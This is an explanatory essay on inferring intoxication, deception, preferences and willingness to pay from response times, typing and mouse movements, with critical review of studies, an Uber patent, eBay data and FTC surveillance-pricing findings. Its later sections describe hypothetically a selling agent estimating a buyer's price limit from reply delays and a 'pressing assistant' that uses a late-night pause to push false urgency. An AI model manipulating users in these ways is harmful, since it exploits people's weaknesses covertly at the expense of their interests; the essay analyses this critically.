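The personal baseline is a sensible part of the design, but new passengers don't have one. The patent suggests comparing them with other users, such as those of the same age or region. A new passenger with a tremor could then look unusual on every trip. The training labels come from sources such as drivers' feedback and incident reports, so the model would learn which passengers drivers find strange, whatever the reason. It could also learn to treat anyone who orders a car outside a bar at one in the morning as a risk.

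Uber obtained the patent in September 2020, and a second patent by O'Herlihy and colleagues (2023) has the same title. Neither the application nor the patents are evidence that Uber built the system or used it on passengers.

### Similar traces from different causes

Some of the changes that Uber's system would look for also happen to sober people. Wobbrock collects experiments on how everyday situations affect phone use, and the study by Althoff and colleagues adds the effects of the hour and of lost sleep:

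| Situation | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Typing with the thumbs while walking | Wrong letters rose from 3.8% to 5.5%, and extra letters from 4.3% to 7.0% |
| Tapping targets while walking at a normal pace | Accuracy fell from 100% to 80% |
| About ten minutes in a room at −10 °C | Taps were 2.5% slower and 4.7% less accurate |
| Browsing on a phone while out in a city | People looked away for 4 to 8 seconds at a time |
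| Typing on a computer during usual sleeping hours | Keystrokes were up to 31% slower |
| One night of less than six hours | Keystrokes were about 4 milliseconds slower |

If someone takes nine seconds to reply "Yes, that works", a single glance at traffic could account for most of the delay. Data from a phone's other sensors might help, since they can often detect when its owner is walking. But people also walk after drinking, so a system that discarded every message sent while walking could miss signs of intoxication.

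A personal baseline can't separate the effects of alcohol from those of other temporary causes, such as tiredness or illness, and it can create false alarms. If an assistant learned someone's normal speed during office hours, their sober typing at two in the morning would look slow. The baseline would need to match the hour, the device and the kind of task, and few people type enough while sober late at night for that. Since most messages come from sober people, many flags could be false, as in screening for a rare disease.

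The studies compared a narrower range of conditions than an assistant would encounter. Lee and colleagues compared people in a laboratory at three levels of alcohol and excluded anyone with a serious health problem. Bae and colleagues compared cannabis use with days without it. They acknowledge that exercise, caffeine, alcohol and stress also change heart rate, one of their main signals, and that separating these causes needs more research. They also cite a laboratory study of ten people that compared cannabis with a placebo and reported 92% accuracy in identifying cannabis use from the way people walked. The placebo helps rule out effects of expectation and setting, but the comparison doesn't show whether the classifier would mistake a tired person for someone who is high.

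To test whether a classifier can identify the cause of a change in behavior as well as detect it, researchers would have to record the same people sober, drunk, short of sleep and ill. They would have to record each state at the same times of day, with people both sitting and walking.

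## Detecting deception from response time and movement

Lying is easier to study than drunkenness, illness or lack of sleep, because an experimenter can simply tell the same people when to lie and when to tell the truth. In more than a hundred experiments of this kind, lies usually took longer than truths. A tool that could reliably detect lies from this delay would improve on human judgement. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pools results from 24,483 people who tried to spot lies unaided, and their average accuracy was 54%.

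### Why a lie can take longer

Suppose an employee spent the morning at a job interview, and her manager asks where she was. She only has to remember to tell the truth, but to lie she has to stop herself from mentioning the interview, invent something else, such as a dental appointment, and check that it fits with what her manager already knows. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) describes a theory that divides lying into four steps: recalling the truth, deciding to lie, constructing the lie and delivering it. Each step can add to the time she takes to answer.

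*Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013) tested parts of this account with coloured squares. People either named a square's colour or lied about it. Lying added more time when they had two or three false colours to choose from than when they had only one, which suggests that constructing a lie takes time. It also added more time when the experimenter told people to lie than when they chose to lie. Most laboratory studies use instructed lies, so they may overstate the delay in lies that people decide to tell.

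The conflict between truth and lie can also affect movement. Suchotzki and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered by moving a Nintendo Wii controller towards one of two options. When they lied, their hands first veered towards the truthful answer.

### The size of the delay

Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 experiments with 3,307 participants. In each experiment, a computer timed at least 20 lies and 20 truths per person. Lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths on average. Dividing the average delay by how much the delay varied from person to person gives a standardised difference, d, of 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished because they found little. If the delays follow a bell curve, a d of 1.05 means that about 85% of people are slower on average when they lie.

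That figure depends on comparing people with themselves. In most of the tests, people's speeds when lying and when telling the truth had a correlation of about 0.88, so slow people were slow at both. This makes it possible to estimate how large the difference would look if a test compared one person's lies with another person's truths:

d between people ≈ 1.05 × √(2 − 2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.51

With an effect size of d = 0.51, a randomly chosen liar would be slower than a randomly chosen truth-teller only about 64% of the time. This estimate uses averages over many answers, and a single answer would be less informative.

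The delay nearly disappears in conversation. Two older meta-analyses of interview studies found effect sizes (d) of 0.02 and 0.13, neither statistically significant, and *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites another that found 0.18. Suchotzki and colleagues blame poor measurement, because researchers often used stopwatches, recorded only a few answers and didn't ask people to reply quickly. But people don't usually reply to a chatbot as fast as they can either, so the interview results may be a better guide to what an AI assistant could detect.

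### Questions that a liar hasn't rehearsed

Many tests based on response time work only if the examiner already knows the truth, so they can't expose a false name if the examiner doesn't know the real one. In the Concealed Information Test, suspects see a real detail of a crime, such as the murder weapon, among similar false ones, and the examiner checks whether they are slower to deny recognising the real one. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* reports that such a test identified 89% of the guilty participants in a mock crime.

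Monaro, Gamberini and Sartori (2017), in *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics*, designed a test for that situation. They recruited 40 Italian speakers at the University of Padua and asked half of them to answer truthfully. The other half each received an identity card with their own photograph and false personal details. They learned the details and recited them twice, with mental arithmetic in between.

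Everyone then answered 32 yes-or-no questions by moving the pointer from a start button at the bottom of the screen to one of two buttons at the top. Eight control questions covered facts the examiner could check, such as hair colour, and everyone answered them truthfully. Twelve expected questions covered details on the card, such as the month of birth. Twelve unexpected questions covered facts that follow from those details, such as the person's zodiac sign or the region where they live. Most honest people know their own sign, but a liar has to work it out from a false birth date.

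The software divided each pointer path into 101 equal time steps. From 13 possible measures, the researchers chose four:

- the number of wrong answers
- the area between the pointer's path and a straight line to the correct button
- the time taken to reach the point farthest from that line
- the pointer's height at step 29, where the two groups differed most

The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on 36 participants at a time and tested them on the other four, until everyone had been in a test group. The classifiers were right for 90 to 95% of people. These results may be slightly too high, because the researchers had used all 40 participants to choose the measures. They then ran a better test on 20 new people, half of them liars, and each classifier got 19 right. On 20 German speakers in Düsseldorf, the classifiers got 18 to 20 right. With groups this small, 19 correct answers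 out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 75% to nearly 100%.

The researchers also tried the classifiers with only some of the questions or measures. On the 20 new Italian speakers, the results were:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All questions and all four measures | 95% |
| Control questions only | 30–60% |
| Expected questions only | 50–55% |
| Unexpected questions only | 90–100% |
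| Wrong answers only | 95–100% |
| Mouse movement only | 65–70% |

The test detects liars mainly by their wrong answers. In the original group, liars got 82 of 240 unexpected questions wrong, compared with 5 of 240 for honest people. Counting mistakes alone worked at least as well as combining them with the mouse data. When the liars had rehearsed their answers, the classifiers did little better than guessing.

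### Typed answers

*Covert lie detection using keyboard dynamics* (Monaro, Galante and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experiment in which people typed their answers to 18 questions. The researchers again trained classifiers on 40 people and tested them on 20 new ones. Besides wrong answers, the classifiers used the delay before the first key, the time from the first key to Enter, the average time per character and the pause before pressing Enter. In the paper's examples, a typical liar took about 3.5 seconds to start typing and paused for 0.74 seconds before pressing Enter, while a typical honest person took 1.6 and 0.46 seconds.

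The typing classifiers were right about 90 to 100% of the new people, but only about 68% when they didn't use the number of wrong answers. Liars answered 81 of 120 unexpected questions incorrectly, and honest people only three.

The researchers then repeated the experiment online with 151 people, whose average age was 41, compared with 23 in the first experiment. The classifiers trained in the laboratory classified 86 to 91% of them correctly. This is stronger evidence than the first test because the participants were more varied and used their own computers. But 297 people had started the experiment. The researchers excluded those who used phones or tablets, didn't finish, or had browsers that failed to record key releases, as well as three people whose first language wasn't Italian.

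The published scores for the best classifier imply that it caught 74 of 86 liars and wrongly flagged two of 65 honest people. More than half of the participants were lying, but most people who sign up for a service give their real name. If 100 of 10,000 new customers used a false identity, a classifier with the same error rates would flag 86 of them and about 305 honest people, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. Because the study tested so few honest people, the classifier could plausibly flag 10% of honest people in wider use, and then only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

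A company may also have few confirmed liars to train a classifier on. Monaro and colleagues therefore trained one on honest people alone, so that it would flag anyone who behaved differently. It caught all ten liars in the new group but wrongly flagged three of the ten honest people.

Ordinary writing involves no unexpected questions, so a classifier can't rely on the answers to them. Monaro and colleagues cite earlier studies of online reviews and chat in which typing patterns correlated with deception. A correlation doesn't establish how often a detector would classify honest writers as deceptive, and people may type slowly only because they are composing text instead of copying it.

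### Comparing a person's answers with one another

Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, used the same three kinds of question in spoken interviews with 60 students. Half of the students pretended to be someone else. The researchers measured the silence between the end of each question and the first meaningful word of the answer:

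| Question type | Honest people | Liars |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.82 seconds | 1.21 seconds |
| Expected | 0.77 seconds | 1.36 seconds |
| Unexpected | 1.72 seconds | 5.90 seconds |

Honest people took about twice as long to answer unexpected questions as control questions, so a slow answer to a surprising question isn't good evidence of lying. The researchers correctly classified at most 74% of single answers to unexpected questions. Using each person's average delays and mistakes on all three kinds of question, they correctly classified up to 98% of people, but they didn't test this method on a new group.

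A comparison within one person can also allow for the fact that some people are always slow. One of the measures that Melis and colleagues tried was:

relative delay = (unexpected − control) ÷ control

Based on the group averages, the relative delay is about 1.1 for honest people and 3.9 for liars. An honest 75-year-old woman might take three seconds to answer control questions and six to answer unexpected ones. Her six seconds are slightly longer than the average liar's delay, but her relative delay is 1.0, close to the average for honest people.

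The relative measures were less accurate in the study, at 77 to 83%. All the students were aged 21 to 29, so there was little age difference to correct for, and dividing by the baseline discarded some useful information. The correction should matter more in a mixed population, but Melis and colleagues didn't test one.

The comparison is also fair only if honest people find both kinds of question about equally hard. Someone with no interest in astrology may hesitate over their zodiac sign but not their hair colour. A person answering in a second language may know the word "blond" but not "Capricorn". Fear can also make the comparison unfair. Suchotzki and colleagues criticise common lie detector tests because the question about the crime is threatening even to innocent suspects, while the comparison questions are not. An honest person may react strongly to an accusation because they fear nobody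 will believe them.

### How people can beat the tests

Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 17 studies in which people learned how a test worked or how to beat it. In these studies, the difference in response time between lies and truths fell to d = 0.13, not significantly different from zero. One simple way to beat the test is to slow down when telling the truth, so that the lies no longer stand out. When experimenters only urged people to lie convincingly, without explaining how, the difference shrank but remained large. Knowing how the test works therefore seems to help more than motivation does. Nine of the 17 studies used a type of test that may be easier to fake than the others, so coaching could have a smaller effect on other tests.

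*Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* (Foucher and Huckauf, 2026) cites evidence that a deadline for each answer makes such tricks less effective. A website would have trouble using deadlines because they would also penalise people who read slowly or use a screen reader.

Monaro and colleagues argue that their typing test would be hard to beat because it can draw on many measures and because liars already try to answer the unexpected questions correctly, but they didn't test this. A liar who knew the method could memorise the zodiac sign and region that match the false birth date and address. Those questions would then no longer be unexpected, and the test would lose most of its power.

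Experienced liars may have long ago prepared answers to questions meant to surprise them. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* leaves open whether such questions would expose people who have faked depression for years, and reports that there are no clear guidelines for writing them. An AI assistant could probably generate new questions for each user, but it would have to choose ones that honest people can answer easily.

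### From instructed lies to real ones

People in these experiments mostly lied because a researcher told them to, and had little to lose if the test exposed them. Of the 114 studies in the main meta-analysis, only four included patients or offenders. Recent work has made the setting more realistic, but researchers still told people to lie. In Foucher and Huckauf's experiment, people chose a card numbered from 1 to 6, and someone posing as a mind reader asked them questions about it, such as whether it was higher than 3. In the 32 people whose answers the researchers could time, truthful answers took 1.1 seconds on average and false ones took 1.9 to 2.1 seconds. Eye movements and blinking didn't differ while people were answering.

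This suggests that the delay can persist in a live conversation, at least with simple yes-or-no questions. But the participants had to work out the true answer and then give the opposite one, which takes an extra step even if nobody is deceived. People who lie about their age or income don't normally have to do that.

People can also respond faster when they lie. In a virtual-reality airport, liars answered a security officer's questions about their belongings faster when lying than when telling the truth.

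Studies also disagree about whether preparation removes the delay. *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* (Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack, 2005) found that lies took longer whether or not people were prepared to lie. The students interviewed by Melis and colleagues were also slower when they gave rehearsed false details. But they were slower to answer the control questions truthfully too, perhaps because switching between lying and telling the truth takes effort. In the mouse study, rehearsed lies were almost impossible to detect.

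Difficult questions can produce some of the same signs in honest people. In *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026), people who answered harder questions on a web page moved the pointer farther, hovered more often and for longer, and reversed its vertical direction more often. Time pressure reduced the hovering. An insurance form with a confusing question about medical history could therefore make many honest applicants look evasive. A tremor or assistive technology can also make honest people look evasive.

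Even methods with more elaborate equipment still need field tests. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between the two methods in a small sample and called for larger studies under field conditions.

### Fraud screening of online forms

BioCatch, which sells identity checks based on typing and mouse movement, also markets software for screening applications for new accounts. It reasons that people enter their own details fluently from memory, while someone using stolen details is more likely to hesitate, make corrections or paste the text. This tests whether applicants are familiar with the details rather than whether they are honest. An applicant who exaggerates their income can still type their name and address without a pause, and someone who has just moved house or is filling in a form for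 a parent may be mistaken for someone using stolen details.

The experiments with false identities offer little support for this kind of screening. Application forms mostly ask for names, birth dates and addresses. Liars expect these questions, and the mouse classifiers were right only 50 to 55% of the time on them. The software could do better against a criminal working through a list of stolen identities, who may not have rehearsed the answers as the liars in the experiments had. The 89% average accuracy in the online typing experiment doesn't show that such screening would work either, because it relied heavily on wrong answers to unexpected questions.

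A bank could use those wrong answers without recording any behaviour. If an applicant enters a birth date of 2 December and later gives their zodiac sign as Capricorn, the form can detect the contradiction from the text alone. To justify recording hesitation as well, a vendor would have to show that the hesitation data catches frauds these checks miss, and report how many honest applicants it flags.

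## Hesitation as evidence of preference and willingness to pay

Hesitation is weak evidence of lying, but it can be better evidence of how close a decision was. Someone with a free Thursday can reply "Yes, that works" at once, while someone with an awkward clash may think for nine seconds before sending the same words. This difference interests sellers because a shopper who refuses a price after long thought may accept a slightly lower one, while a shopper who accepts instantly might have paid more.

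### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists and economists often explain the link between hesitation and preference with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence for one or the other and keeps a running total that starts at zero. They choose the first option if the total reaches an upper boundary, +a, and the second if it reaches a lower boundary, −a. The average rate at which evidence builds up is v, and the amount of random variation from moment to moment is s.

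According to the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, the model grew out of Abraham Wald's 1945 statistical procedure for deciding between two hypotheses. Neuroscientists later recorded neurons in monkeys that were judging which way dots moved on a screen. The neurons' activity rose faster when more of the dots moved together, and reached the same level just before each decision. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes the model as the fastest way to reach a given level of accuracy.

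If the boundaries stay fixed and the person starts with no bias, two formulas, which appear in slides from Princeton University, describe the result:

mean decision time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av ÷ s²)

chance of choosing the better option = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2av ÷ s²))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. With a and s both set to 1, the formulas give:

| Rate of evidence, v | Mean decision time | Chance of choosing the better option |
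|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (indifferent) | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 (weak preference) | 0.92 | 73% |
| 2 (strong preference) | 0.48 | 98% |

A person's choice suggests which option they prefer, and a faster choice suggests a stronger preference. Neither is conclusive, because noise can make someone with a weak preference decide quickly or choose the option they like less.

Careful people also take longer to decide because they wait for more evidence, which the model represents by moving the boundaries further apart. A careful person with a strong preference (a = 2) takes 1.00 units of time on average, longer than the 0.92 units taken by a less careful person with a weak preference (a = 1). An observer who doesn't know how careful someone usually is can therefore mistake caution for a weak preference. The total response time also includes reading the question and moving a hand to the mouse, which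 have nothing to do with preference.

### How a selling agent could estimate a buyer's limit

Suppose an AI agent is selling a camera lens to someone who would pay at most $130. The agent doesn't know that limit. In the model, the buyer's v depends on the gap between the limit and the offer, and in this invented example it changes by 1 for every $20:

v = (limit − offer) ÷ 20

Let a and s be 1, and let one unit of time be ten seconds. At $170, v is −2, so the buyer will almost certainly refuse, and quickly. At $120, v is 0.5, so the buyer will probably accept, but slowly.

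The agent has to infer the buyer's limit from the reply and how long it took. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates et al., 2021) does this with Bayesian inference, which weighs each possible preference by how well it would explain the reply and its timing. This buyer replies when the running total has moved a distance of 1, so the most likely rate, v, is 1 divided by the time taken, with a minus sign if the buyer refuses. If the buyer refuses $170 after five seconds, or half a unit of time, the most likely v is −2, which puts the limit at $130.

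To combine several replies, the agent can use a formula that follows from the same model:

estimated limit = [sum of (offer × seconds) + 200 × (acceptances − refusals)] ÷ total seconds

Slow replies count for more, because they suggest that the offer was close to the limit. If the agent starts with no idea of the limit, three offers might go like this:

| Offer | Reply | Time | Estimated limit so far | Margin of error |
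|---|---|---|---|---|
| $170 | Refuses | 5 seconds | $130 | ±$28 |
| $140 | Refuses | 9 seconds | $122 | ±$17 |
| $120 | Accepts | 9 seconds | $130 | ±$13 |

The margin is one standard deviation, so the true limit has about a two-in-three chance of falling within it. The agent would have estimated $128, give or take $18, using only the two refusals and the acceptance, so the timing reduces the uncertainty by about a quarter. The buyer has already bought the lens for $120, but the agent could use the estimate the next time the buyer wants something similar.

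Suppose the doorbell rings while the buyer is looking at the first offer, and the refusal takes 25 seconds instead of five. The estimate after three offers becomes $149, with a margin of only $10. This is further from the truth than the estimate without the interruption, but its margin is narrower, because the formula counts the 20 seconds at the front door as serious thought about paying $170. If the agent asked for $145 next time, the buyer would refuse about four times out of five.

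A developer could make the agent ignore very long delays, but some of those would be real deliberation. The example also assumes the agent already knows how cautious the buyer is and how strongly they react to each extra dollar. An agent would rarely know these things, and three replies are far too few to learn them as well.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

*Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) tested whether people reason like this when they bargain. In each round, a seller offered a voucher that was worth nothing to the seller and between 0 and 100 points to the buyer. Only the buyer knew the exact value. If the buyer refused the first price, the seller could make one more offer, but a deal then was worth a fifth less to both of them. A buyer who valued the voucher at 60 might refuse a price of 40. Accepting would bring a profit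 of 20, while accepting a second offer at a price of 30 would bring a profit of 30, reduced by a fifth to 24.

The buyer's answer always appeared after 11 seconds, so in the hidden version of the game the seller couldn't tell how quickly the buyer had decided. In the visible version, the seller's screen showed when the buyer decided, but not what the decision was. In both versions, buyers took longer to refuse good prices than bad ones, as the model predicts.

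Sellers didn't always use the timing of buyers' decisions. In an experiment with 90 people, sellers who could see the timing from the start made little use of it. Those who first played a version with the timing hidden, then one with it visible, did use it, and cut their prices less after slow refusals. The only change in their instructions between the two versions was a line about seeing the buyer's decision in real time, which may have drawn their attention to the timing.

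Some buyers tried to protect themselves. In the second half of the experiment, buyers decided faster when sellers could see their timing. This helped only partly, because their decision times still reflected how good the offer was. After a refused first offer, sellers earned 13.7 points on average when they could see the buyer's timing and 10.7 when they couldn't. Buyers earned 18.4 points when their timing was visible and 21.1 when it was hidden, though this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.1).

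In the model, a person can speed up only by settling for less evidence, which makes the worse choice more likely. For a buyer with a weak preference (v = 0.5), halving the distance to the boundaries cuts the mean decision time from 0.92 to 0.24 and the chance of making the better choice from 73% to 62%. Slowing down, by contrast, has no built-in disadvantage, as Konovalov and Krajbich point out, unless the other side may lose patience or the offer may disappear.

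In a second experiment, 66 people made new offers to buyers from earlier rounds, and the screen showed how many seconds each buyer had taken to refuse. Nobody told them how to interpret the times, but 57 of the 66 tended to ask for more after slower refusals. Sellers who saw the times earned 14.1 points on average, compared with 11.6 for sellers who had bargained without them. The same comparison in the first experiment, where people had to judge the delay themselves, found no gain. Written times therefore seem easier to exploit than a delay that a busy seller has to notice, and software can record times to the millisecond.

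Outside the laboratory, many people say they pay attention to timing. Konovalov and Krajbich surveyed 179 Americans who had bargained before, and 44% said they noticed how long the other person took to respond. Only the size of the offer was a more common answer.

### Doubts that a choice conceals

Timing can also reveal information that a person's choice hides. In *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information*, Frydman and Krajbich (2022) put 72 students into groups of eight and had them guess in turn whether the correct answer was A or B. Each student received a private hint that was right two-thirds of the time, and could see the earlier guesses but not the hints behind them. If the first two students guess A, a third whose hint points to B may sensibly guess A too, and so may everyone who follows. Economists call this an information cascade. It can lead a whole group to the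 wrong answer because the later guesses no longer reveal anyone's hint.

Hesitation revealed some of these hidden hints. Students who went along with the majority took 1.9 seconds on average if their own hint agreed with it and 3.9 seconds if it didn't. In half of the rounds, the screen displayed how long each earlier student had taken, and the others made use of it. Frydman and Krajbich looked at students in fourth place or later whose hint contradicted the guess just before theirs:

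| Previous guess | Followed own hint, times displayed | Followed own hint, times hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 66% | 43% |
| Fast | 33% | 38% |

When students could see the times, they were twice as likely to trust their own hint after a slow guess as after a fast one. Seeing the times helped most in rounds where the first two hints were both wrong, raising these students' average winnings from 11 to 30 cents out of a possible dollar. Across all rounds, their winnings hardly changed.

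The students took about as long to decide when others could see their decision times as when the times were hidden. But they had no reason to hide their doubts, because nobody's winnings depended on what the others guessed. The bargaining experiment is a better guide to how people behave when revealing hesitation costs them money.

### Replies that take hours on eBay

People in these experiments had little to do except decide, but in ordinary life other activities can also delay a response. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) analysed 1.02 million eBay negotiations from 2012 and 2013, in which sellers had 48 hours to answer each offer. Buyers could tell how long a reply took but not what the seller had been doing before sending it.

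Even so, the replies followed the pattern from the laboratory. As first offers rose from 20% to 100% of the list price, the median time to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8 hours. As offers rose from nothing to 70%, the median time to refuse rose from 1.3 to 1.8 hours. Slow refusals often came from sellers who were close to accepting. Even after Cotet and colleagues adjusted for the size of the buyer's next offer, sellers who had taken longer to refuse the previous one were more likely to accept it.

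Records of past sales can't show that the offer itself caused the delay, since generous buyers may choose different items or different sellers. The researchers therefore made 3,586 offers of varying size to 200 sellers of trading cards. Higher offers again brought faster acceptances. They also brought slower refusals, but this difference was statistically significant only when the researchers included offers that sellers had let expire.

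Response time is a much less reliable signal for an individual seller than across a million negotiations. Cotet and colleagues individually analysed 1,127 sellers with at least 50 acceptances or refusals. About 69% tended to accept better offers faster, but only 53% tended to refuse better offers more slowly, which is barely above chance. The ordinary drift-diffusion model also predicted far too few very long delays, and to fit them the researchers had to add time for sleep, work and interruptions. A selling agent could allow for the time of day in the same way, but it could not tell whether a brief interruption had caused a particular delay.

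eBay sellers could have hidden their hesitation by setting a price at which the site would accept or refuse offers automatically, but 62% didn't. More experienced sellers accepted offers faster. Cotet and colleagues attribute this to lower caution, perhaps because these sellers handle more negotiations, and don't present it as an attempt to disguise their limits.

Buyers didn't exploit the delays either. Only about 10% made a second offer after a refusal, and they were less likely to do so after a slow refusal, even though that was when a second offer had the best chance of success. The researchers considered whether buyers had lost patience, gone to another seller or cooled on an impulse purchase, but found no clear support for any of these explanations. A software agent bargaining for thousands of customers could make a second offer after every slow refusal, though none of these experiments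 tested such an agent.

### Mouse movements and tailored prices

Most online shops display a price and wait, so a shopper can hesitate without refusing an offer. The shop has to infer hesitation from pauses, scrolling and pointer movements. Under the drift-diffusion model, a slow shopper is probably close to indifferent, so a small discount might win the sale, while a shopper who buys at once probably didn't need one. Hesitation could therefore lower a shopper's price, even though slow buyers in the bargaining experiment received worse second offers than fast ones. The effect differs because the seller in that experiment compared buyers who had all refused the first offer, and a slow refusal was a sign that the buyer would pay more.

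In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set prices for particular people or groups. The staff examined documents from six companies: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey. These companies provide tools or services to at least 250 businesses, including grocery stores, clothing shops, online casinos and sports betting companies.

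Some tools can record how far down a page a shopper scrolls, how much of a video they watch and whether they highlight a product's name with the mouse. Mouse movement and inactivity can also inform guesses about what a shopper wants. According to the FTC's press release, retailers can track mouse movements and use them to tailor prices.

The staff illustrated this with a visitor to a sports betting site who lingers on the homepage or moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab. The site responds with a pop-up of popular sporting events to encourage a bet. Much like the selling agent, the site treats hesitation as a sign that a small push might work. But the example is hypothetical, and the site changes what the visitor sees, not the odds or the price.

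A pharmacy, for example, might leave regular customers out of a promotion because they would probably buy anyway, and send discount codes to customers who seem likely to stop buying. Loyal customers then pay more than uncertain ones for the same product, even though the list price is the same. The pharmacy relies on purchase history, but a shop could use hesitation for the same purpose.

The findings are good evidence of what these tools can do, but much weaker evidence of what any seller has done. The FTC can't publish companies' trade secrets, so its examples are hypothetical and it doesn't link any practice to a named retailer. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went further in the press release, saying that retailers frequently use people's personal information to set targeted prices, "down to their mouse movements on a webpage". The staff's summaries don't establish how often sellers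 use mouse movements this way, or whether any shopper has paid more because of them.

Some of the six companies objected to how their products were described. The Record's *‘Surveillance pricing’ means higher costs for consumers, preliminary FTC report says* quotes a Mastercard spokesperson denying that the company provides surveillance pricing. Revionics said its software uses no individual consumer data and doesn't recommend prices for specific people. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, but their denials show why a list of six names isn't evidence of what each company's product does.

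The commissioners voted 3–2 to publish. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against, argued that the staff should finish the study first, because they had not yet established a definite effect on prices. The staff acknowledged that the work was unfinished. Several of the companies claimed that their tools raised revenue by 2 to 5% or profit margins by 1 to 4%. These figures cover whole products, so they don't isolate the effect of tracking hesitation, and part of the gain may come from lower costs.

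Researchers have observed some kinds of targeted pricing directly. The FTC's *The Rise of Surveillance Pricing*, a separate staff overview of public sources, cites a study in which online grocers set different prices for different delivery postcodes and changed them several times a day. An outsider can check for location-based pricing by entering two addresses. Pricing based on hesitation is harder to detect, because two shoppers rarely move a mouse in the same way and neither can see the other's price.

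A regulator enforcing a pricing law might need to show that a particular seller changes prices or discounts when shoppers hesitate. Investigators could examine the seller's pricing rules and records. They could also send visitors with the same location and purchase history to the same page at the same time, and have half of them hesitate. If the hesitant visitors repeatedly received different prices or discounts from the others, that would be strong evidence. A single shopper who pauses, comes back and finds a higher price has much weaker evidence, because the shop may have raised the price for everyone in the meantime.

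## How an assistant could profile and manipulate users

The operator of an assistant that someone uses every day can collect months of pauses, corrections and late-night use, and combine them with what the person writes about work, health and money. The resulting profile can be much fuller than one an online shop could build from a few minutes of hesitation during a single visit. The operator can also try different ways of influencing the person and keep the ones that work.

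### Linking accounts by typing rhythm and wording

Typing rhythm could link someone's work account to another they use under a false name to ask about a divorce. *TypeNet* (2020) describes a neural network that checks who is typing, whatever the text, trained on 55 million keystrokes from 68,000 people and tested on up to 100,000 others. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020) proposes matching anonymous typing to verified samples and reports error rates below 5% for such methods.

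That rate applies to checking one sample against one claimed identity, which is easier than searching a long list. At an error rate of 5%, comparing an anonymous account with a million known ones would produce about 50,000 false matches, probably along with the correct match. Comparing it with the 200 employees of a company would produce about ten false matches. Typing rhythm is therefore most useful to a searcher who already has another clue, such as an employer or a town. It may also become less reliable over time, since Parkinson, Khan and colleagues found that errors rose sharply within seven weeks.

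The wording of a prompt can identify its author without any timing data. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) studied 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 users in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Half of the prompts were under about 100 characters. The researchers trained classifiers on 16 prompts per user and tested them on others. The best classifier identified the author 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Nearly all of this accuracy came from word choice. A classifier that used only ten measures of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, was right 25% of the time.

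Word choice also reflects topic, so someone who asks about the same project twenty times may be easy to recognise for that reason alone. The true author was also always on the list. When the system instead had to decide whether the author was on it, its equal error rate was 38% at best, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. People could partly disguise themselves by having a program paraphrase each prompt, which cut the success rate to 42.9%, but swapping a few adjectives and adverbs for synonyms made almost no difference. Patel and colleagues used internet addresses as labels for users, although several people can share an address and a person's address can change. They argue that cleaner labels would give better results.

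### Inferences stored in memory

An assistant's memory feature can carry conclusions about a user from one conversation to the next within a single account. In October 2026 a post on X claimed that ChatGPT was secretly writing a psychological profile of every user, but *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (Tech Times UK, 2026) pointed out that the study behind the claim is much narrower.

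*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed records that 80 regular ChatGPT users had obtained under EU data protection law. For 65 of these users, the records contained memories that ChatGPT had saved about them, 2,050 in all. Only 4% of the memories followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. About half (52%) contained psychological information, most often a wish or goal. One recorded a fear of failure over big career decisions. Personal data appeared in 28% of the memories, and 7% included especially sensitive data, mostly about health.

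OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and lets them review and delete its memories. It also says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unprompted, so the health entries suggest a gap between policy and practice. The exact percentages are less certain because they come from a language model, whose labels for personal data matched those of human checkers 74% of the time.

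Most memories stayed close to what people had written. The paper's figure of 84% is a generous estimate, because it counts words in a memory that appear anywhere in the user's history. A language model rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

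These memories came from text. If an assistant also stored judgements based on timing, a mistaken one could shape its advice for months, long after anyone could check the evidence. For example, it might note that someone "is anxious about spending" after a nine-second pause that happened because the doorbell rang.

### From a pause to a pressing offer

A profile becomes a tool for manipulation when an assistant uses it to exploit a weakness or to influence someone covertly, instead of giving them reasons. This could happen in a loop of four steps. Suppose it is 11.47 at night and someone is discussing a pair of $240 headphones with a shopping assistant. They type "I'll take", delete it and stop for nine seconds. The table compares an assistant that presses for a sale with a benign twin:

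| Step | Pressing assistant | Benign twin |
|---|---|---|
| Observe a trace | Deleted words, a nine-second pause, a late hour | The same |
| Estimate a state | Probably tired and undecided | The same |
| Choose the wording, offer or moment | "Only two left, and the price ends at midnight" | "I can keep these in your basket until tomorrow" |
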